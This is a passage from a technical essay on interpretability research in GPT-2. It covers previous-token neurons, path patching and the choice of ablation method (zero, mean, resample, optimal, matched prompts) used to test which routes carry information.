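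Lad and colleagues fit such findings into a general four-stage scheme. In the first stage, detokenization, early layers combine nearby tokens. In the second, feature engineering, the model builds more abstract properties of the text but makes little progress toward a prediction. In the third, prediction ensembling, which starts about halfway through the network, the model turns these properties into candidates for the next token. In the fourth, residual sharpening, the last layers remove weak candidates. In support of the first stage, Lad and colleagues found that early layers in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models direct more of their attention to the previous five tokens than later layers do. Across 11 models, the number of prediction neurons peaked about 85% of the way through the network.

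In this scheme, layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Medium probably lie near the transition from detokenization to feature engineering. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries are fuzzy and that several stages can run at once, so the scheme can't assign a particular neuron to a stage. It does suggest why previous-token neurons might become rarer in later layers. A neuron in layer 12 may combine the previous token with many others, so its activation would no longer depend mainly on that token.

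Neurons of the same family may also function differently in different layers. In the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, Voita and colleagues found token detectors for no more than about 1,500 tokens in any one layer, but for over 10,000 tokens across all layers. Each layer's detectors mostly responded to tokens that detectors in earlier layers did not. If previous-token neurons follow the same pattern, those in layers 4 and 6 may respond to different tokens, but no published count shows whether they do.

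### Persistence over training

The list of universal neurons also changes during training. Nandan and colleagues examined their copies of GPT-2 Small after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training. They defined persistence as the share of universal neurons at one checkpoint that are still universal at a later one. Overall persistence was above 80%. It was consistently above 90% in the last two layers, 10 and 11, and lowest in layers 2 to 5.

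Layers 2 to 5 of a 12-layer model cover 17% to 50% of its depth, which includes the range where GPT-2 Medium has most of its previous-token neurons. But Nandan and colleagues did not separate neurons by family, so their result doesn't show that previous-token neurons are less stable than others. Syntax or topic neurons could account for the difference.

A neuron may also lose its universality through only a small change. If its excess correlation falls from 0.52 to 0.49, it no longer counts as universal, even though it responds to almost the same tokens. Lower persistence in layers 2 to 5 could mean that more neurons there are close to the threshold. In that case, the universality filter would also miss more of the previous-token neurons in these layers, making their true number harder to estimate.

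New universal neurons also appear. The universal share rose from 4.74% to 5.56% between the first two checkpoints. At least 80% of the earlier group was still present, so at most about a third of the later group can be new.

### Replication in other models

No published study appears to have replicated the layer range in a larger or newer model. Gurnee and colleagues repeated part of their study on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same pattern, but this check covered only prediction and suppression neurons. The work on Llama and other models shows when previous-token information arrives and fades, but does not count the neurons that respond to it.

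A search for previous-token neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, would show whether their layer range depends on relative depth. If it does, these neurons should be most common in about layers 8 to 13. If the model instead needs a fixed number of layers to locate the preceding position, they should stay near layers 4 to 6.

The explanation based on position encoding predicts that previous-token neurons appear earlier in RoPE models, so these models would test it. Pythia-160M is convenient because Gurnee and colleagues have already identified its universal neurons. But it also runs attention and MLP in parallel, so a difference from GPT-2 could have more than one cause. Training two models that differ only in how they encode position would give a clearer answer.

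## Tracing the routes that carry previous-token information

Suppose a component in layer 8 behaves differently at "she" in "On Monday, she left" depending on whether the previous token was a comma. This information has to travel from the comma's position to "she" along a route, which is a chain of components that pass it on. Usually several routes are available.

The shortest route uses a previous-token head, which copies the comma's embedding (the token's original vector) into the residual stream at "she", where the layer 8 component can read it. Unigram neurons that activate on commas add their output vectors to the stream at the comma in the first two layers, so the stream may hold more than the embedding by the time the head runs. A later head copies some of that output to "she" too. Once either signal arrives there, a previous-token neuron in layer 5 can respond to it and write its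 own signal, which the layer 8 component can also read.

One head, one unigram neuron and one previous-token neuron therefore make four routes:

- comma embedding → head → layer 8 component
- comma embedding → unigram neuron → head → layer 8 component
- comma embedding → head → previous-token neuron → layer 8 component
- comma embedding → unigram neuron → head → previous-token neuron → layer 8 component

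If three heads look back one position instead of one, there are twelve.

### How the number of routes grows

Routes multiply because a residual network adds each layer's output to its input, so a signal can pass through a layer or skip it. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, made this explicit by writing out the network's formula. With two blocks $f_1$ and $f_2$, the output is

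$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big).$$

The input $y_0$ appears four times, once for each path. Each added block doubles the number of paths, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths, and deleting one block removes half of them. GPT-2 Medium has 48 blocks, one attention block and one MLP block in each of its 24 layers, so it has about 281 trillion paths.

The count for previous-token information is smaller. If we count only routes that move the signal once, from the comma's position to the next, a neuron in layer 5 has 192. The move can happen in any of the six attention layers from 0 to 5. The signal can also pass through or skip each of the five MLP layers from 0 to 4, at the comma's position before the move and at the next position after it, so each attention layer gives $2^5 = 32$ routes. A neuron in layer 6 has 448 routes. Counting the 16 heads in each attention layer separately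 raises the layer 5 figure to 3,072.

Most of these routes probably carry very little. In an image classifier with 54 blocks, Veit and colleagues found that the training signal reaching the input shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on a path. Paths through more than about 20 blocks contributed almost nothing, although most paths are longer than that. Deleting any one block did not noticeably change accuracy, except for the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. In a comparison network without residual connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting 10 of the 54 blocks left about one path in a thousand, but the error rate was still only around 0.2.

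*On residual network depth* (2025) develops this view and treats added depth as mathematically analogous to adding models to a mixture. But the paths are not separate models, because in the formula above $f_2$ is nonlinear and receives a sum, so what one path contributes depends on what arrives by the other. We also can't tell from the number of paths whether two of them carry the same information without examining the weights along each path and the signals that pass through them.

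### Splitting a neuron's input among its sources

The place to start is the neuron's input. Because the residual stream is a sum, so is the quantity that a neuron computes from it:

$$w_{\text{in}} \cdot x = w_{\text{in}} \cdot e + w_{\text{in}} \cdot p + \sum_{h} w_{\text{in}} \cdot o^{h} + \sum_{\ell} w_{\text{in}} \cdot m^{\ell}.$$

Here $e$ is the current token's embedding, $p$ is the position vector, $o^h$ is the output of head $h$, and $m^\ell$ is the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$. Each term measures how much one source pushes the neuron toward or away from its threshold on this token.

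A head's term splits further, by the position it copied from:

$$w_{\text{in}} \cdot o^h_d = \sum_{s \le d} A^h_{ds}\,\left(w_{\text{in}}^{\top} W_O^h W_V^h\right) r_s.$$

The vector in brackets depends only on the model's weights. Its dot product with a token's embedding gives the input the neuron would receive from the head if the head attended to that token alone. A researcher can compute this for all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary without running the model on any text. For a comma neuron fed by a previous-token head, tokens that contain a comma should have the highest values.

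The same product works for the route through a unigram neuron, with the neuron's output vector $u$ in place of the embedding. The result, $w_{\text{in}}^{\top} W_O^h W_V^h\, u$, is a single number that measures how strongly the head connects the two neurons. Multiplying it by the head's attention weight and the unigram neuron's activation gives the route's actual contribution to the later neuron's input.

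Layer normalization complicates the calculation slightly. Gurnee and colleagues fold its trained part into the neuron's weights. The remaining part subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. All sources on a given token are divided by the same standard deviation, so the shares still add up, but removing a source would change the standard deviation and so slightly change all the other shares.

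Suppose a comma neuron has a bias of −4. At "she", it receives 2.5 from the comma's embedding through one head, 1.8 from a unigram neuron's output through the same head, and 1.2 through a second head. The contributions from all other sources sum to zero. The total input is 5.5, or 1.5 after the bias, which gives an activation of about 1.40. The first head supplies 78% of the input, by two routes. That percentage alone doesn't show what would happen if the head were missing, because the effect also depends on the threshold and the behavior of later components.

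### A worked case in GPT-2 Small

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, used this product of weights to find first-layer neurons that respond to the general character of a text. The main obstacle was that a head's attention weight on one token depends on all the other tokens in view, because softmax divides each token's score by a sum over all of them.

Gibson wrote each attention weight as a positional factor times a content factor, divided by the sum of these products across positions. The positional factor is the attention a position would get if every token in the text were the same. In six of the twelve heads in GPT-2 Small's first layer, this factor falls off slowly with distance, so the sum covers many tokens and differences between them tend to average out. The sum was moderately stable within a text and similar across most texts, so Gibson measured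 it once, on a "calibration text", and treated it as a constant.

With the current token fixed as "the" and the position fixed at the middle of the model's context, each vocabulary token then makes a constant contribution to each neuron, and the combined push from the six heads is

$$\sum_i \text{pos}_i \cdot \text{contribution}[j, x_i]$$

for neuron $j$, where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $\text{pos}_i$ its positional factor. Gibson ranked neurons by how strongly individual tokens could push them, kept more than a hundred, and read off the tokens at the two extremes. For neuron 704, the largest positive contributions came from tokens such as "favour", "colour", "Labour" and "London", and the largest negative ones from "favor", "color", "center" and "Texas". The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. It had not activated on the calibration text, so the weights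 alone revealed what it responds to.

To check the approximation, Gibson ran the model on 1,000 random texts and computed the true push from the six heads. The median correlation with the prediction was 0.95, and the median share of variance unexplained was 14%. The approximation did worse on unusual text. For a neuron that activates on religious writing, it consistently underestimated the push in the Bible, where common words such as "the" occur at atypical rates.

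The product of weights still applies to previous-token neurons, but the averaging does not, because a previous-token head concentrates its attention on one position. If it puts nearly all its attention there, the attention weight is close to 1 and no averaging is necessary. A head that puts 60% of its attention there on average is harder to handle, because the percentage varies from text to text and a researcher has to measure it on real examples.

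Depth is a bigger difficulty. Heads in the first layer copy embeddings and position vectors that come straight from the weights. A head in layer 4 copies a stream to which four layers have already added their outputs, so a researcher tracing the signal back to the comma also has to split that stream among its sources. Gibson studied only the first layer in detail and left out models with rotary position embeddings, where a head's preference for one token over another can change with position.

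### Direct effect, total effect and path patching

A model's weights show what information a route could carry. To find out whether the model uses that route, researchers change the signal on it and observe what happens downstream.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) uses three components to distinguish total effects from direct effects. A affects B both directly and through C. Changing A's output everywhere and observing B gives the total effect. Changing only the value that passes from A to B, while C still receives the original, gives the direct effect. When B is the model's output, the direct effect is the part of A's influence that doesn't pass through any later component. Li and Janson describe the same relationship in terms of connections, and show that replacing a component's output is equivalent to replacing the signal on every connection that leaves it.

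Changing the signal on one connection is known as path patching. To test the connection from a previous-token head to a comma neuron, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on a text with the comma and on a copy with another token in its place, and save the activations from both runs.
2. Run the comma text again, but compute the neuron's input as if the head had written its output from the other text. Everything else that the neuron reads keeps its value from the comma text.
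3. Let the neuron's new activation pass on to the later layers, and record the change in the output.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes such experiments in terms of senders, receivers and frozen components. In this example, the head is the sender and the neuron is the receiver. Freezing the components between them matters, because otherwise the head's changed output could also reach the neuron through an MLP layer in between, and the experiment would measure several routes together. Barez and colleagues write the effect of the connection from $i$ to $j$ as

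$$s_{ij}(x) = m\big(f(x)\big) - m\big(f(x_{[e_{ij} \leftarrow \tilde h]})\big),$$

where $f$ is the model, $m$ is the chosen measure, such as a logit difference, and $\tilde h$ is the replacement signal on the connection $e_{ij}$.

Path patching can distinguish two arrangements that look the same when researchers patch whole components. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component may affect the output only through a second component, or it may affect the output directly while the second one reads its signal and boosts or cancels it. Replacing the signal on a previous-token head's direct connection to the output changes nothing if the head affects the output only through the comma neuron, but it has an effect if the neuron merely amplifies a signal that already reaches the output directly.

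Gurnee and colleagues combined weights and path ablation on a connection in the opposite direction, from a neuron to a head. A head that puts all its attention on the marker that opens a text is effectively off, because the median head of GPT-2 Medium copies about 19 times less from that marker than from an average token. Gurnee and colleagues used the weights to score every neuron by how much it should increase a given head's attention to the marker. For head 0 of layer 5, they took the highest-scoring neuron in layer 4 and deleted its contribution from that head's input alone. The head's attention to the marker fell and its output grew, as expected from the weights.

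The choice of replacement token determines what the test can detect. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 Small prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 50-", for which the model usually predicts another number. When they added random noise to the input of head 5.6, the probability of a number fell from 88.1% to 82.5%. When they instead used the input from a prompt with a different number, the probability was 88.0%. This fits their guess that the head helps detect that the token is a number and has little to do with which number it is. Similarly, swapping a comma for a semicolon tests whether a route carries information about which punctuation mark was there, while swapping it for a word also tests whether the route carries the fact that there was punctuation.

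### How much one route explains

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also extended path patching from single connections to whole routes. They write out the model's formula with a separate copy of the input for each path. For the two-block network above, this gives

$$f_2\big(f_1(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_1(x_1) + x_0.$$

A hypothesis lists the paths that matter. To test it, researchers feed the original text to those paths and a different text to all others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same.

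They applied the method to the induction heads of a model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer, and no MLP layers. Induction heads continue the pattern A B … A with B. In the standard explanation, a previous-token head writes a copy of A at B's position, and this copy enters the induction head's *key*, the vector that determines which positions it attends to. According to this explanation, the head's *query*, which it compares with the keys, and its *value*, which holds the content it copies, depend only on the tokens at their own positions.

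In the hypothesis scores below, 0% corresponds to the claim that the two induction heads don't matter at all, and 100% means that the loss on every token stays the same.

| Part of the induction heads' input | Standard explanation | With more first-layer routes |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | about 53% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The large gains for the value and the query came from first-layer heads that attend to their own position. These heads transform the current token's vector, and the induction heads evidently use this version as well as the original. The current token's identity therefore reaches the induction heads by several routes.

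The key is the part that depends on the previous token. Letting the original text reach it only through the clearest previous-token head explained about half of the effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then let all eight first-layer heads supply the previous token but no earlier tokens, and the score hardly changed. It improved once they restored a window of three recent tokens for both the key and the query. At least one other first-layer head spreads its attention over several recent tokens, which would help the model recognize longer repeated phrases.

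Alternative routes for recent tokens accounted for only part of the missing half. One induction head also copied tokens that tend to recur in a text, whatever came before them. When the paths for that behavior were added to a hypothesis that already included the window of recent tokens, the score for the whole hypothesis rose from 55.2% to 73.5%. A low score for one route can therefore mean that the receiving component also does something else.

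A high score is also ambiguous, because it shows only that the listed routes are sufficient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical voters. With five such routes, any three would explain the output perfectly, and a hypothesis listing only those three would imply that the other two are unimportant, even though they carry the same information.

### Whether parallel heads carry the same information

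Separating where previous-token heads attend from what they move helps show whether the heads are copies of one another. Bushnaq and colleagues did this using the rank-one matrices into which they had split their four-layer model's weight matrices. Each of these pieces reads the stream along one direction and writes along another. The training procedure looked for pieces that add up to the original matrix, only a few of which are needed on any given input. The rest had to be removable in any combination, including combinations that the procedure selected to do as much damage as possible. A piece can span all the heads in a layer, so the method doesn't assume that each head has its own function.

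A head's attention score is then a sum over pairs of one query-matrix piece and one key-matrix piece. In the second attention layer (layer 1), the query matrix had 15 active pieces and the key matrix had 48. Ablating one of the query pieces sharply reduced attention to recent tokens across heads, while ablating any other had no distinguishable effect on it. That query piece and one key piece both mattered on nearly every token, and together they raised the score strongly for nearby positions and weakly or not at all for distant ones. This pair had its largest weights in the clearest previous-token head, L1H1 (layer 1, head 1), but also had substantial weights in others.

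These heads thus largely share the computation that determines where they attend. To compare what the heads move, Bushnaq and colleagues measured how much the directions they read from the residual stream overlap across heads, and did the same for the directions they write to. They gave more weight to directions in which the data vary, and used random matrices as a baseline. They left out head L1H4, which showed little previous-token behavior.

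The directions that the heads read overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly less, while those they wrote to overlapped about as much or slightly more. The main exception was L1H1 and L1H2, whose combined read-and-write matrices were more alike than chance would predict, though the two heads wrote to quite different directions. Bushnaq and colleagues write that there appears to be "very limited, but nonzero, redundancy" in what the heads read.

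Even if the heads are not exact copies, they could be redundant for a particular fact. A comma's vector differs from other tokens' vectors in many directions. One head might carry a direction that separates punctuation from words, and another a direction that separates very common tokens from rare ones. The two might overlap no more than expected by chance, yet a later component could use either to help tell a comma from most other tokens. Whether it does depends on its input weights, so comparing the heads is not enough to tell.

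Because the heads share an attention pair, they are also poor backups for one another. If several heads copy the comma but all depend on the same query piece to find it, changing that piece affects them all.

In this model, the same query piece also pairs with a key piece that is active on punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This second pair works at longer distances and draws attention in most of the layer's heads to earlier commas, periods and line breaks. A component that responds to a comma several tokens back could therefore get its information partly through different weights from one that responds only to a comma just before the current token.

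### Neurons that behave alike

Routes can also run in parallel through neurons. Besides the near-duplicate unigram neurons, Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a text. The number of apparent duplicates puzzled them, because one neuron with an output vector twice as long could have the same effect as two.

They list five possible explanations, without testing them by ablation. Each suggests a different result if a researcher removed one of the duplicates:

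| Explanation | Likely result of removing one neuron |
|---|---|
| Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favors spreading a computation over several neurons | The signal gets weaker |
| Dropout, which sets random values to zero during training, favors having spares | The other neurons still supply the signal |
| The neurons are leftovers that were useful earlier in training | Little changes |
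| The neurons share common triggers but respond to different rare ones | The damage is mostly in the rare cases |
| The neurons form an ensemble whose separate errors average out | The signal gets a little noisier |

The weight-decay explanation depends on the penalty using squared lengths. A neuron with an input vector of length 1 and an output vector of length 2 has a penalty of $1 + 4 = 5$. Two neurons with the same input vector and output vectors of length 1 have the same combined effect, but their total penalty is $2 \times (1 + 1) = 4$. The dropout explanation is weaker for these models because they were trained with dropout on the output of the whole MLP layer, not on individual neurons.

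Exact copies would have the same weights as well as similar activations. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for each neuron's closest match by input weights and by output weights, and found very few literal duplicates. They think this supports the last two explanations in the table, different rare triggers and ensembles. Universal neurons had much closer matches than other neurons did, so duplication may be uncommon in the network as a whole. Duplication was more common in GPT-2 Small than in GPT-2 Medium or Pythia-160M.

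Two neurons can respond to the same thing with different input weights if the same fact appears in the stream in more than one form. One comma neuron might mainly read the copied embedding, while another reads the copied output of a unigram neuron. Their activations would be highly correlated, but an ablation that cuts one neuron's route could leave the other active. Splitting each neuron's input among its sources would show whether they use different routes. The duplicates that Gurnee and colleagues single out are not previous-token neurons, so how common such pairs are in that family remains an open question.

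### Neurons that write back what they read

A previous-token neuron strengthens a signal already in the stream if its output vector points in roughly the same direction as its input vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, call this enrichment. They call the opposite case, in which the output cancels the input, depletion. They measured both using the cosine similarity between a neuron's input and output weights, which is close to 1 for pure enrichment and −1 for pure depletion.

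They studied 12 recent models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which use gated neurons. A gated neuron has two input vectors and multiplies the results:

$$a = \sigma(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth function similar to or the same as GPT-2's. In conditional enrichment, the neuron writes roughly along $w_{\text{in}}$, but only when the stream also contains the unrelated direction $w_{\text{gate}}$.

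In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons wrote along one of the directions they read, with a cosine cut-off of 0.5. In layers 7 to 11 of 28, the share reached about half. More than 80% of these neurons were conditional enrichment neurons. This type dominated the early-middle layers of all 12 models, while the last layers tended more toward depletion. The cosines were rarely close to 1, and Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the neurons add related information instead of repeating their input exactly. For example, a neuron might detect "Ireland" and write "Dublin". They have not yet tested this with ablations.

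Their results don't transfer directly to GPT-2, whose neurons are not gated. Gerstner and Schütze note that depletion in GPT-2 is most common in earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all very frequently active neurons have nearly opposite input and output weights, and that most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network. In GPT-2 Medium, the first quarter is layers 0 to 5, which overlaps with the layers where previous-token neurons are most common. But those frequently active neurons are not universal, and a neuron that activates only after commas is off most of the time, so the pattern may not apply to it.

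The most relevant comparison for a previous-token neuron is between its output vector and the copy of the comma that a head has already written, $W_O W_V\, e_{\text{comma}}$. If the two point the same way, a later component that reads this direction receives the signal from both, and removing the neuron leaves the head's copy in place. If they point in opposite directions, the neuron weakens the head's signal, and removing the neuron strengthens it. If they are unrelated, the neuron has written the information in a new direction, and components that read it there depend on this neuron or on others that write the same direction.

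## Running a single ablation and reading a small effect

If the weights suggest that later components depend on a previous-token neuron, a researcher can test this by ablating the neuron and measuring how much the output changes. A small change may mean that the neuron is unimportant or that the ablation was a poor test. The result depends on the value that replaces the neuron's activation, the positions where it is replaced, the prompts and the output measure. Even with good choices for all of these, ablating a neuron that carries useful information can have little effect.

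### The replacement value

The simplest ablation replaces an activation with zero. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for most activations. If an attention head adds roughly the same vector on every token, later layers adapt to that vector during training, and zeroing the head removes both the vector and any information the head carries. Zero is a more natural choice for universal neurons in GPT-2, because most of them have activations near zero on most tokens.

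Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average, which preserves the constant part. If a comma neuron has an average activation of 2 after commas and 0 elsewhere, and 5% of tokens follow a comma, its mean is 0.1, so mean and zero ablation would give nearly the same result. For other components, the mean may be a value that never occurs. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, mentions a pair of neurons whose joint activations lie on a circle. Their mean is the center, which their actual activations never reach.

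The mean also depends on the text used to compute it. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied a neuron in Pythia-70M that is active on German text. They ablated it on German text by setting it to its average activation on English text. An average over German text would have left the neuron about as active as before, so the model would have kept the information that the text was German.

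Resample ablation replaces an activation with the one from another input, usually a random one. The model does produce such values, but they can carry false information. For example, if the other input has a comma in the right place, the neuron will signal a comma where the original input has none.

Li and Janson use this to divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information about the current input. Spoofing is the insertion of information that doesn't belong there, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put later layers into a state that never arose in training. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the component with the constant that does the least damage:

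$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_X\left[\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X,a),\, \mathcal{M}(X)\big)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X,a)$ is the model's output on input $X$ with component $\mathcal{A}$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that output is from the intact model's output $\mathcal{M}(X)$. Gradient descent, starting from the mean, finds the constant $a^*$. Zero, mean and random resample ablation also use values unrelated to the current input, so they delete the same information. None of them can do less damage than $a^*$, because the expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants. Any damage beyond that of $a^*$ is therefore due to spoofing.

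Li and Janson ablated single attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 Small on the task of identifying who receives something. For the median component, optimal ablation increased the loss by only 11.1% as much as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. So for a typical component, most of the loss increase from the common methods was not due to lost information. The differences may be smaller for a neuron that is usually off, since zero is already close to its usual value.

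Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared replacement values for individual units inside attention heads in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They ablated a random half of these units in OPT 1.3B, which predicts the next token correctly 55% of the time without ablation. Accuracy fell to about 42% with zero or mean ablation and to between 26% and 30% with values resampled from random characters, random tokens or generated text. Setting each unit to its most common value kept accuracy slightly higher than mean ablation did, at 44.5%. A large effect from resampling may therefore partly reflect how unusual the source text was.

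The distance between the original value and its replacement also matters, because later components may respond differently to small and large changes.

### Changing only the previous token

For a previous-token neuron, the most informative replacement activation usually comes from a prompt that differs only in the previous token. Suppose the original prompt is "On Monday, she left" and the other has "when" in place of the comma. Any difference in the neuron's activation at "she" is then due to the previous token. Inserting the activation from the "when" prompt removes the neuron's information about the comma and leaves its other information intact. Zero or mean ablation would also remove anything the neuron contributes about "she" or the wider context, so a drop in performance could come from losing that information or from losing the information about the comma.

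Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the same advantage with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The model's activations reflect the language, the landmark and the fact that the sentence is about a location. Replacing them with activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while replacing them with activations from an Italian version of the sentence changes only the language.

Li and Janson call this a partial ablation because the replacement still depends on the input. They consider this a drawback when measuring a component's overall importance, since the remaining information may help the model. But it is useful for isolating one kind of information, and it also avoids much of the spoofing. In their test, the component rankings from optimal ablation had a rank correlation of 0.907 with those from replacement from matched prompts, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

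In matched prompts, the two alternatives have to occupy the same number of token positions, or everything after them will shift. The researcher should also record the neuron's activation on both prompts. If a semicolon activates a comma neuron almost as strongly as a comma does, swapping the activations changes almost nothing, so the lack of an effect on the output doesn't show whether the model uses the neuron.

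| Replacement | Activation of a comma neuron after a comma | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | may be far from the component's usual value |
| Mean | 0.1 if 5% of tokens follow a comma | depends on the text and may never occur |
| Random resample | its value on unrelated text | can insert false information |
| Optimal constant | the constant that does the least damage | has to be found separately for each task |
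| Matched prompt | its value with another token before the current one | requires suitable pairs of prompts |

Even a matched replacement creates an unusual state, because the neuron indicates that there was no comma while other components still represent one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many intervention methods often produce activations outside the model's natural range. Such activations could change the output through a pathway that the model never uses on real text.

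Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested for this by adding hidden pathways to GPT-2 Small and three larger models. The pathways were inactive on all test prompts, so they could affect the output only after an intervention. The distance between the altered activation and natural ones was a poor indicator of whether an intervention had worked through a hidden pathway. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons leaving their normal range. This is reassuring for swaps in GPT-2, although the check can miss unusual combinations of activations when each neuron stays within its normal range.

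### Positions

A neuron has a separate activation at every position in the text. Ablating the comma neuron only at "she" tests the signal it writes there. Ablating it at every position also removes what it wrote after earlier commas, which attention heads in later layers might copy to "she". If ablating it everywhere has a much larger effect on the prediction at "she", the model is probably using the signal from earlier positions.

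Testing every neuron at every position takes a lot of compute, because each combination of neuron and position needs a separate run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B. GPT-2 Medium has about 100 million for a prompt of the same length.

Mean ablation also requires choosing whether to average over all positions or over a single position in many texts. Neuron 1168 in the first layer of GPT-2 Small shows why this choice matters. It tends to activate when the current token has already appeared well back in the text. Its most useful input comes from head 5 of the same layer, which attends to copies of the current token and passes on their position vectors. The earlier those positions are, the more the head raises the neuron's input.

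That signal is ambiguous by itself, because a token near the start of the text gets the same high input from head 5 even if it has no earlier copy. The other heads in the layer together remove most of this ambiguity by roughly cancelling the decline in head 5's input as position increases. Most of them attend to nearby tokens, so their contributions depend mainly on the current position. After about the first 200 tokens, a token without an earlier copy gets a nearly constant input, and a repeated token gets more.

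If a researcher replaces these other heads' outputs with their averages at the same position, the heads' positional contributions remain and the heads appear irrelevant. Averaging over all positions would remove those contributions, and the neuron would start to respond to early tokens as if they were repeated ones. Preserving position is reasonable if the aim is to find only information beyond position, but it hides a contribution that the neuron depends on.

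The same thing can happen with a previous-token neuron. A head might add 1.2 to the neuron's input whatever the previous token is. Mean ablation of the head would preserve this amount, even if the neuron could never reach its threshold without it.

### Prompts and the output measure

Averaging an ablation's effect over ordinary text can make an important neuron look unimportant. If ablating a comma neuron raises the loss by 0.2 on tokens that follow a comma, and those are 5% of all tokens, the average increase over all tokens is only 0.01.

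Quirke and colleagues tested the effect of ablating the same neuron on two kinds of German text. In the fully trained model, ablation raised the loss by a little over 10% on proceedings of the European Parliament and more than doubled it on selected three-token sequences that are common in German. They chose these sequences because the neuron mattered for them, so the larger figure doesn't describe German text in general. It does show where the neuron has its effect, which an average over all German text would hide.

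The output measure can also hide an effect. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend logit differences for exploratory work because components add to the residual stream, and their contributions to the logits are roughly additive too, unlike their effects on probabilities. For example, if an ablation lowers the right answer's logit by 1, a probability of 0.5 falls to 0.27, but a probability of 0.999 falls only to 0.997. Accuracy is even less sensitive, because it doesn't change until another answer becomes the most likely.

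Logit differences can also mislead, because an ablation that damages the model indiscriminately can lower one answer's logit more than the other's and look like a specific effect. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest checking the individual logits too, and computing several measures from the same run.

A researcher can also measure a later component instead of the model's output. Mueller did this in Pythia-70M with features, which are patterns of activation that an auxiliary network extracts from a layer. An earlier study had found a feature in layer 3 that helps continue numbered lists, but none of its inputs, because the study kept only features that changed the output. Mueller instead measured the activation of the layer 3 feature and found a chain of inputs. Some features in layer 0 responded to all commas, some in layer 1 only to commas in lists of numbers, and later ones to the lists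 themselves.

Previous-token neurons in layers 4 to 6 have many layers after them, so they may mainly influence other components. Measuring the activation of a later neuron that reads their output could reveal an effect too small to see in the logits.

### Three ways to combine two routes

Even with a suitable replacement value, prompt and measure, the effect of ablating one component depends on how the model combines its output with those of other components. Suppose information about a comma reaches a later component by two routes with strengths $a$ and $b$. Each strength is 1 when its route is intact and 0 when a researcher removes that route. The table shows three simple rules for combining $a$ and $b$, all of which output 1 when both routes are intact.

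| Output | Remove one route | Remove both routes | Restore one route after removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(a+b)/2$ | falls by 0.5 | falls by 1 | rises by 0.5 |
| $\min(1,\, a+b)$ | no change | falls by 1 | rises by 1 |
| $\max(0,\, a+b-1)$ | falls by 1 | falls by 1 | no change |

With the additive rule, each single ablation lowers the output by 0.5, and the two drops add up to the drop from removing both routes. With the saturating rule, $\min(1, a+b)$, either route is enough, so neither single ablation lowers the output. This makes it look as though neither route matters, although together they produce the whole output. With the last rule, the output needs both routes, so each single ablation lowers it by 1, and adding the two drops would count the same effect twice.

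Ablating one component tests whether it is necessary while everything else is intact, so the measured effect is not a fixed share of the output that belongs to that component.

A neuron's threshold can produce something close to the last rule. For example, the comma neuron has a bias of −4 and receives 4.3 through one head and 1.2 through another, so its activation is about 1.40. Removing the second head's contribution, which is 22% of the input, lowers the activation by 87%, to about 0.19. Removing the first head's contribution turns the neuron off entirely, so the two losses add up to far more than 100%.

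Attention can produce something close to the saturating rule, because an attention weight can't exceed 1. If a head attends to only two positions, the weight on one of them is $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is its score minus the other's. Suppose $s$ is −2 without any information about the comma, and each of two previous-token neurons adds 6 to it. The weight is nearly 1 with both neurons, 0.98 with only one, and 0.12 with neither. A researcher who ablated the neurons one at a time would see almost no change in the head's attention.

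### Noising and denoising

The last column of the table suggests a second experiment, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. The researcher runs the model on a corrupted prompt, in which a key piece of information is different, and inserts one activation from the original, or clean, prompt. In noising, the researcher does the reverse, running the model on the clean prompt and inserting an activation from the corrupted one, for example by replacing the comma neuron's activation in "On Monday, she left" with its value from the "when" prompt.

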